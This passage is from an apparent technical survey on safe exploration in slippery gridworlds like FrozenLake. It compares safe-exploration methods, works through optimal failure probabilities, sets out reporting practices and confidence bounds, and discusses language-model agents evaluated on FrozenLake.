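| | S.S. Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous space, 425 trials | Ignores slips | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| | S.S. Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| Simulated arm, 55 trials | Ignores slips | 36.4% | 50.9% |
| | S.S. Explorer, less assumed noise | 81.8% | 3.6% |
| | S.S. Explorer, more assumed noise | 76.4% | 0% |

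Allowing for slips helped in all three settings, but the perfect record on the grid didn't carry over to continuous space. The method had to change there because tracking exact safe sets became too difficult. Shinde and colleagues dropped the condition that the robot must always be able to return, so it could get stuck. In about 23% of the continuous trials, it neither reached the goal nor violated safety. When they let the robot become less cautious whenever it ran out of places to explore, it succeeded 88.5% of the time, but violations rose to 9.9%.

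They also tried the method on a real arm, which had to push past Pringles cans filled with different amounts of rocks and foam. It reached the other side without tipping any can too far in both layouts they showed. The comparison method knocked cans over, but it headed for the goal and ignored safety. The idea can work on hardware, but two layouts are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

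S.S. Explorer requires known slip probabilities, the robot's exact position, and a starting area where a safe action is always available. Danger must also increase gradually, so that the robot gets a warning before it is too late. A crater whose sides get steeper meets this requirement, but a FrozenLake hole comes without warning. Even with a complete map of the holes, the method would never leave FrozenLake's top row, because no cell below it guarantees a safe return.

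Another method with a similar name shows how protection can weaken as movements become less reliable. *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses recovery actions to keep the HalfCheetah robot from falling, and one test added random noise to all of its actions. The average number of falls rose from 164 without noise to 182 at a noise level of 0.05, 388 at 0.10 and 1,659 at 0.20. The counts varied greatly between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The jump at 0.20 makes sense because the noise was then about as large as the recovery actions, so the next disturbance could cancel out a correction.

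### Rare accidents are hard to learn about

On a small grid, an agent can visit the same dangerous cell thousands of times and learn how often it falls there. In continuous space, it may never be in exactly the same situation twice, so it has to estimate rare dangers from a few accidents in similar ones.

Li and colleagues saw the effect in simulated navigation tasks with fixed and moving hazards. Early in training, their agents underestimated the future safety cost of their actions and exceeded the cost limit. The researchers' method for keeping exploration within the limit made little difference in these tasks, and they concluded that underestimating rare costs was the main bottleneck.

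Their explanation closely resembles the reason ordinary Q-learning overestimates rewards. An agent that also tries to keep its costs low favours actions with low estimated costs, even when those estimates are low only because the agent has been lucky so far.

Caution didn't always help in Li and colleagues' driving tests either. When overtaking on a two-lane highway, a cautious rival method crashed in 97 of 2,000 runs and ran out of time in 887. Their own method crashed in 99 and never ran out of time. Both methods had only one training run per task, so the results could differ with another random seed. Still, the rival's extra caution seems to have prevented few crashes while often keeping it from finishing, much like the FrozenLake agents that stay near the start.

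### The case for an unrealistic test

An unrealistic toy test can still be useful, because it can reveal why a method fails even if it doesn't predict how often the method will fail elsewhere. Shinde and colleagues' comparison method violated safety in 65% of trials on the grid because it ignored slips. The same weakness led to violations in about half of the trials in continuous space and with the simulated arm. The grid results alone would have been a good reason not to put that method on a robot.

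Grids also make it easier to separate the causes of an agent's errors. Li and colleagues had to compare their agents' cost estimates with recorded runs to learn that the estimates were too low. On a small grid, a researcher could calculate the true risk of every action and see where an agent's estimates go wrong.

A programmer can also add many of the missing features one at a time, for example by making slips come in runs, changing the slip probability halfway through training, or occasionally giving the agent the wrong cell number. If violations rise after one such change, the cause is clear. In a realistic simulator, all of these may happen at once, which makes the cause harder to identify.

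But adding speed, several moving objects and uncertain positions to the same grid would soon make it too large to solve exactly, and so remove one of its main advantages. Some difficulties, such as recognising a danger the agent has never met, arise only when there are too many situations to visit, so studying them requires larger tests. Leike and colleagues saw their grids as a starting point and named 3D worlds with realistic physics as a next step.

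## How should results from slippery gridworlds be measured and compared?

A score on a slippery gridworld means little without the best possible score on the same board, because researchers use the same name for boards of very different difficulty.

### One name, several boards

Gymnasium lets users change FrozenLake's map, success rate and rewards. An older version only let them choose the map and switch slipping on or off. Both versions call the environment FrozenLake-v1, so a reader can't tell from the name how slippery the ice was.

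Papers also change the step limit. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on slippery ice and allows only 10 moves per episode, instead of the usual 100 on the small map.

| Version of FrozenLake | Board | Slip probability | Reward at the goal | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium, small map | 4×4 | 2/3 | 1 | 100 |
| Gymnasium, large map | 8×8 | 2/3 | 1 | 200 |
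| Drăgan and colleagues | 4×4 | 20% | 1 | Not given |
| Amani and colleagues | 10×10 | 10% | 6 | 1,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | Grid drawn in text | 2/3 | 1 | 10 |

To see how much the slip probability matters by itself, we can keep the 4×4 map and recompute the best policy. At a slip probability of 20%, each sideways slip has a probability of 0.1. With no step limit, the agent can move between cells 0, 4 and 8 without any risk until it slips into cell 9. All four cells therefore have the same probability of failure, y. Write t for the probability of failure from cell 10. The best actions in cells 13 and 14 give failure probabilities of 0.2y and 0.1y, which leaves two equations:

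- y = 0.8 · 0.2y + 0.1y + 0.1t
- t = 0.8y + 0.1 · (0.2 + 0.8y) + 0.1 · 0.1y

The bracket in the second equation is for cell 6, where the agent's best option is now to go back up to the top row, falling 20% of the time on the way. The solution is y = 0.02/6.51, or about 0.3%, so the agent can reach the goal 99.7% of the time.

That policy is extremely slow. It often pushes against the edge and waits for a slip, and slips are now rare. It needs 200 moves on average just to reach cell 9, and 800 if the slip probability is 10%. A 100-step limit therefore lowers the best success rate noticeably:

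| Slip probability | Best success rate, no step limit | Best success rate within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 82.4% | 74% |
| 20% | 99.7% | About 89% |
| 10% | 99.97% | About 94% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

A success rate of 80% within 100 steps is impossible on the first of these boards, good on the second and mediocre on the third.

The optimal policy that Drăgan and colleagues used as their reference averaged 0.85, lower than the 89% in the table. Their policy may have been optimal for a different objective, such as discounted reward. For example, a policy that waits for a slip in cell 4 but heads straight for cell 9 from cell 8 succeeds about 87% of the time. Researchers who report an optimum should therefore state the discount factor and step limit they used.

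Changing the slip probability can also reverse the ranking of two policies, so a test at a single slip rate would give a misleading picture of both. At the default rate, the patient policy that is best without a step limit succeeds in nearly three-quarters of 100-step episodes, while the shortest-path policy succeeds in about 4.5%. At a slip probability of 20%, the shortest-path policy succeeds in about 73% of episodes, and the patient policy in only about 30% because it usually runs out of steps.

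### What to report

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Map, slip rule and rate, rewards, step limit | Each one changes the best possible score |
| Total falls and total moves during training | The finished policy's record leaves out the damage done while learning |
| How often the finished policy falls, reaches the goal and runs out of time | An agent that never leaves the top row has a perfect record on falls |
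| The best possible result on the same board | Some falls are unavoidable |
| Results for every random seed | An average can hide a few dangerous runs |
| What the agent knew before training | A map of the hazards could prevent most falls by itself |
| Results at several slip rates and on unseen maps | A policy may suit only the board it was trained on |

Total moves matter because a fall ends the episode. An agent that falls after five moves in every episode falls 20 times in 100 moves. An agent that makes 100 moves per episode and falls at the end of half its episodes has half as many falls per episode, but a fortieth as many per move.

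Researchers should compute the optimum for each unseen map. Gymnasium's map generator guarantees a path from start to goal, but that path may have holes on both sides for most of its length. An average over random maps depends on how many have such paths.

### Calculating the finished policy's risk

Researchers don't have to estimate a finished policy's risk by running it. Once the policy is fixed, each cell has one set of probabilities for the next cell, which makes the board a Markov chain. Write π(s) for the policy's action in cell s and F(s) for the probability of ever falling from there. Then

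F(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · F(s′), summed over all cells s′

with F = 1 in a hole and F = 0 at the goal. On the 4×4 map this gives eleven linear equations, one for each cell where the agent makes a choice. If the policy chooses at random, the right-hand side becomes an average over its actions.

For the best policy on the default board, F is 3/17 in cell 2 and 4/17 in cell 10. Cell 6 lies between them, and a move toward either hole there gives

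F(6) = (1 + 3/17 + 4/17) / 3 = 8/17

This matches the 9/17 chance of reaching the goal from cell 6.

Some policies can stay on the ice forever, and for these the equations have more than one solution. For the policy that always chooses "up", setting F to either 0 or 1/2 across the top row satisfies them. The correct solution is the smallest one, here 0.

A program can compute F by starting with F = 1 in the holes and 0 everywhere else, then applying the formula repeatedly. After k rounds, F(s) is the probability of falling within k moves, so 100 rounds account for the usual 100-step limit. The same procedure gives the success rate if the value is set to 1 at the goal and 0 in the holes. Subtracting both probabilities from 1 gives the probability of running out of time.

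This calculation needs the true slip probabilities, which the designer of a gridworld knows even if the agent doesn't. It also assumes that the policy's choice depends only on the current cell. A language model that reads the whole history of an episode may act differently on two visits to the same cell, so researchers usually have to estimate its risk from trials.

### What zero failures can prove

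Suppose a policy finishes n independent test episodes without a fall. If its true probability of falling is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent never falls in n independent test episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on its fall rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 500 episodes without a fall, the bound is 0.6%, or one fall in about 170 episodes. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a fall, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. A single fall raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

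These bounds apply to tests of a fixed policy. During training, the policy changes, and the outcome of one episode affects how the agent acts in the next. The Cautious RL agent's 500 learning episodes without a fall were therefore not 500 trials of its final policy.

A training record of 500 episodes without a fall is evidence about the average risk over those episodes. If the average were above 0.6%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no falls, even though the policy kept changing. But the final policy could be much more dangerous than the average. If an agent stays in a safe area for 490 episodes and then learns a route on which it falls 5% of the time, it still has a 60% chance of getting through the last 10 episodes without a fall.

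Researchers also can't tell how often training goes wrong from many episodes of a single training run. An unlucky slip early in training might lead some agents to a bad route and leave others unaffected. Researchers need to repeat the whole training process, and n becomes the number of training runs. If none of 20 runs produces a dangerous agent, the true rate of dangerous agents could still be as high as 14%.

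### When researchers discard the worst runs

Leike and colleagues trained each of their two algorithms on every grid with 20 random seeds, then removed the worst-performing 25% of runs. They explain that this greatly reduced variance, because A2C was sometimes unstable when its policy lost its randomness (entropy collapse).

In a safety test, the five discarded runs could be the most important. Suppose 15 of the 20 agents never fall and five fall in every episode. The fall rate is 25% across all runs, but 0% after removing the worst quarter. If each run had a 20% chance of producing an agent that always falls, there would be an 80% chance of getting at most five such agents, and discarding the worst five runs could hide all of them.

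Removing the worst runs does less harm to the argument in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Leike and colleagues wanted to show that standard algorithms fail at these problems, and the agents failed even without those runs. The removal would be a serious flaw in a paper that claimed an algorithm was safe. It also makes comparisons between algorithms less fair, since an unstable algorithm gains more from it than a stable one does. Plotting all 20 runs as separate points would show both the typical result and the collapses.

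Reporting the best score from training has a similar effect. Drăgan and colleagues ran each model three times and reported the highest reward reached during training. Their best ordinary neural network scored 0.86, slightly above the 0.85 scored by the policy they considered optimal. Their estimate of the optimum was probably too low, but the maximum of many noisy measurements also tends to be too high.

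This second effect grows with the number of evaluations. If a policy truly succeeds 67% of the time and each evaluation has 256 episodes, the best of 20 independent evaluations will average about 72%. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing a policy on one set of episodes and measuring it on a fresh set.

### Testing where decisions matter most

Running a finished policy from random starting points can find dangerous cells that the policy rarely visits from the usual start, but can't show that none remain. Pranger and colleagues propose importance-driven testing, which uses a model of the board to choose where to test the policy.

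Their method ranks each state by how much the agent's next action can affect safety. Write e(s, a) for the highest probability of staying safe if the agent takes action a in state s and the best possible actions afterwards. The importance of the state is

rank(s) = max e(s, a) − min e(s, a), with both taken over all actions a

On default FrozenLake, when the agent's only aim is to stay out of the holes, cell 4 has a rank of 1/3. Choosing "left" there gives the agent a 96% chance of never falling in, compared with 63% for "down". Cell 0 has a rank of only about 0.01 because no single action there makes much difference.

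The testing works in rounds:

1. For every state, the program calculates an upper and a lower bound on the policy's safety. The upper bound assumes the safest possible action wherever it hasn't yet checked the policy, and the lower bound assumes the most dangerous one.
2. It marks a state as safe if the lower bound meets the safety requirement, and as unsafe if the upper bound falls short of it.
3. It looks up what the policy does in the highest-ranked states and removes the other actions there from the model.
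4. It repeats these steps until the bounds are close together.

For the policy trained from a fixed start on the lava grid, the method classified all 196 states after looking up only 33 decisions. A version that used the same bounds but chose states at random had to look up almost every decision. Ordinary testing from random states found few of the unsafe states.

The saving isn't very important on a board that small. Looking up the decisions took the random version 0.41 seconds in total, and a researcher could instead query the policy in all 196 states and solve the equations for F. The ranking would help little on default FrozenLake, since eight of the eleven cells are next to a hole and have nearly the same rank.

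The method becomes more useful as the number of states grows. Pranger and colleagues also tested policies that another team had designed to keep a simulated drone safe in wind, using a model with 25,517 states. At the two highest noise levels, the tests still found 15 and 775 states where the policy was unsafe although a safer choice existed.

For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, they grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. This reduced the number of test runs by up to a factor of five but lost the safety guarantee, because the policy could still make an unsafe decision in an untested state. Even the full method guarantees safety only if its model has the right slip probabilities, and it requires a policy that always takes the same action in a given state.

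### Language models on the ice

Researchers have recently started using FrozenLake to train and test language models as agents. The model receives the map as text and writes its next moves, often after some reasoning. Unlike a Q-learning agent, it is shown where the holes are and may have been trained on text about FrozenLake before its first episode.

In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues measured success on 256 fixed starting situations:

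| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.56% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.83% |
| Small Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters), trained with reinforcement learning | 21.48% |

Unlike the two large models, the small one was trained, so Wang and colleagues present its score as good for its size. The same score appears in their experiments with models trained only on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, so this model had probably never been trained on FrozenLake.

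The differences are also too small to rank the models with confidence. GPT-4o succeeded in 68 of the 256 episodes and the small model in 55. If the episodes were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 7 percentage points, which is larger than the 5-point difference.

These scores are far below the 74% that is possible in 100 steps on the standard 4×4 map, but the models had only 10 moves. Even the best policy would reach the goal on that map just 4.1% of the time in 10 moves, calculated with the same recursion as for 100 steps. All three models scored far above 4.1%, so their boards must have been easier than the standard one, for example because the goal was closer to the start. We can't tell how well the models did without knowing the best possible score on those boards.

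The follow-up paper, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), reports much higher scores. Two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model peaked at 67.0% and 83.6% on FrozenLake during training with PPO, and a 7-billion-parameter model peaked at 85.0%. Because these are peak scores and the models were trained on FrozenLake itself, the increase since the first paper doesn't measure progress on a fixed test.

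*RAGEN-2* also tests a method for choosing training data. The model attempts each starting situation several times, and the method keeps the situations where the model's rewards varied most. The idea is that the model can learn little from a situation where every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

On slippery ice, though, rewards can vary even when the model makes the same decisions. Choosing data this way raised the 3-billion-parameter model's peak from 67.0% to 77.9% with the training algorithm PPO. With GRPO, another training algorithm, it lowered the peak from 70.9% to 67.9%. When Wang and colleagues increased the randomness of the environment from 0% to 100%, success rates fell with and without the method. The method helped at up to 50% randomness, but its advantage had disappeared by 80%.

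That experiment rightly tests a range of slip rates. But the best possible success rate normally also falls as moves become less reliable. Plotting this maximum beside the models' scores would show how much of their decline came from worse decisions.

Neither paper uses FrozenLake mainly as a safety test. Besides success, *RAGEN* tracks the length and variety of the model's outputs, the variation in its rewards and the stability of training. *RAGEN*'s success rate doesn't separate falls from timeouts, but recording how each episode ended would.

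Other researchers use FrozenLake to test whether a model can cope with boards it hasn't seen. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) trains a model on 4×4 boards without slips, where each tile has a 20% chance of being a hole, and also tests it on slippery ice. The slippery test directly measures whether behaviour learned with reliable moves still works when moves become unreliable.

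*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the layout instead. It trains on 10,000 generated boards from 2×2 to 9×9, with random starts and goals, and its board descriptions are meant to make the model learn the rules by acting. The goal is at most two moves away on a 2×2 board but can be 16 or more moves away on a 9×9 board. A model could therefore fail on most of the large boards and still have a respectable average over all sizes, so results for each size would be more informative.
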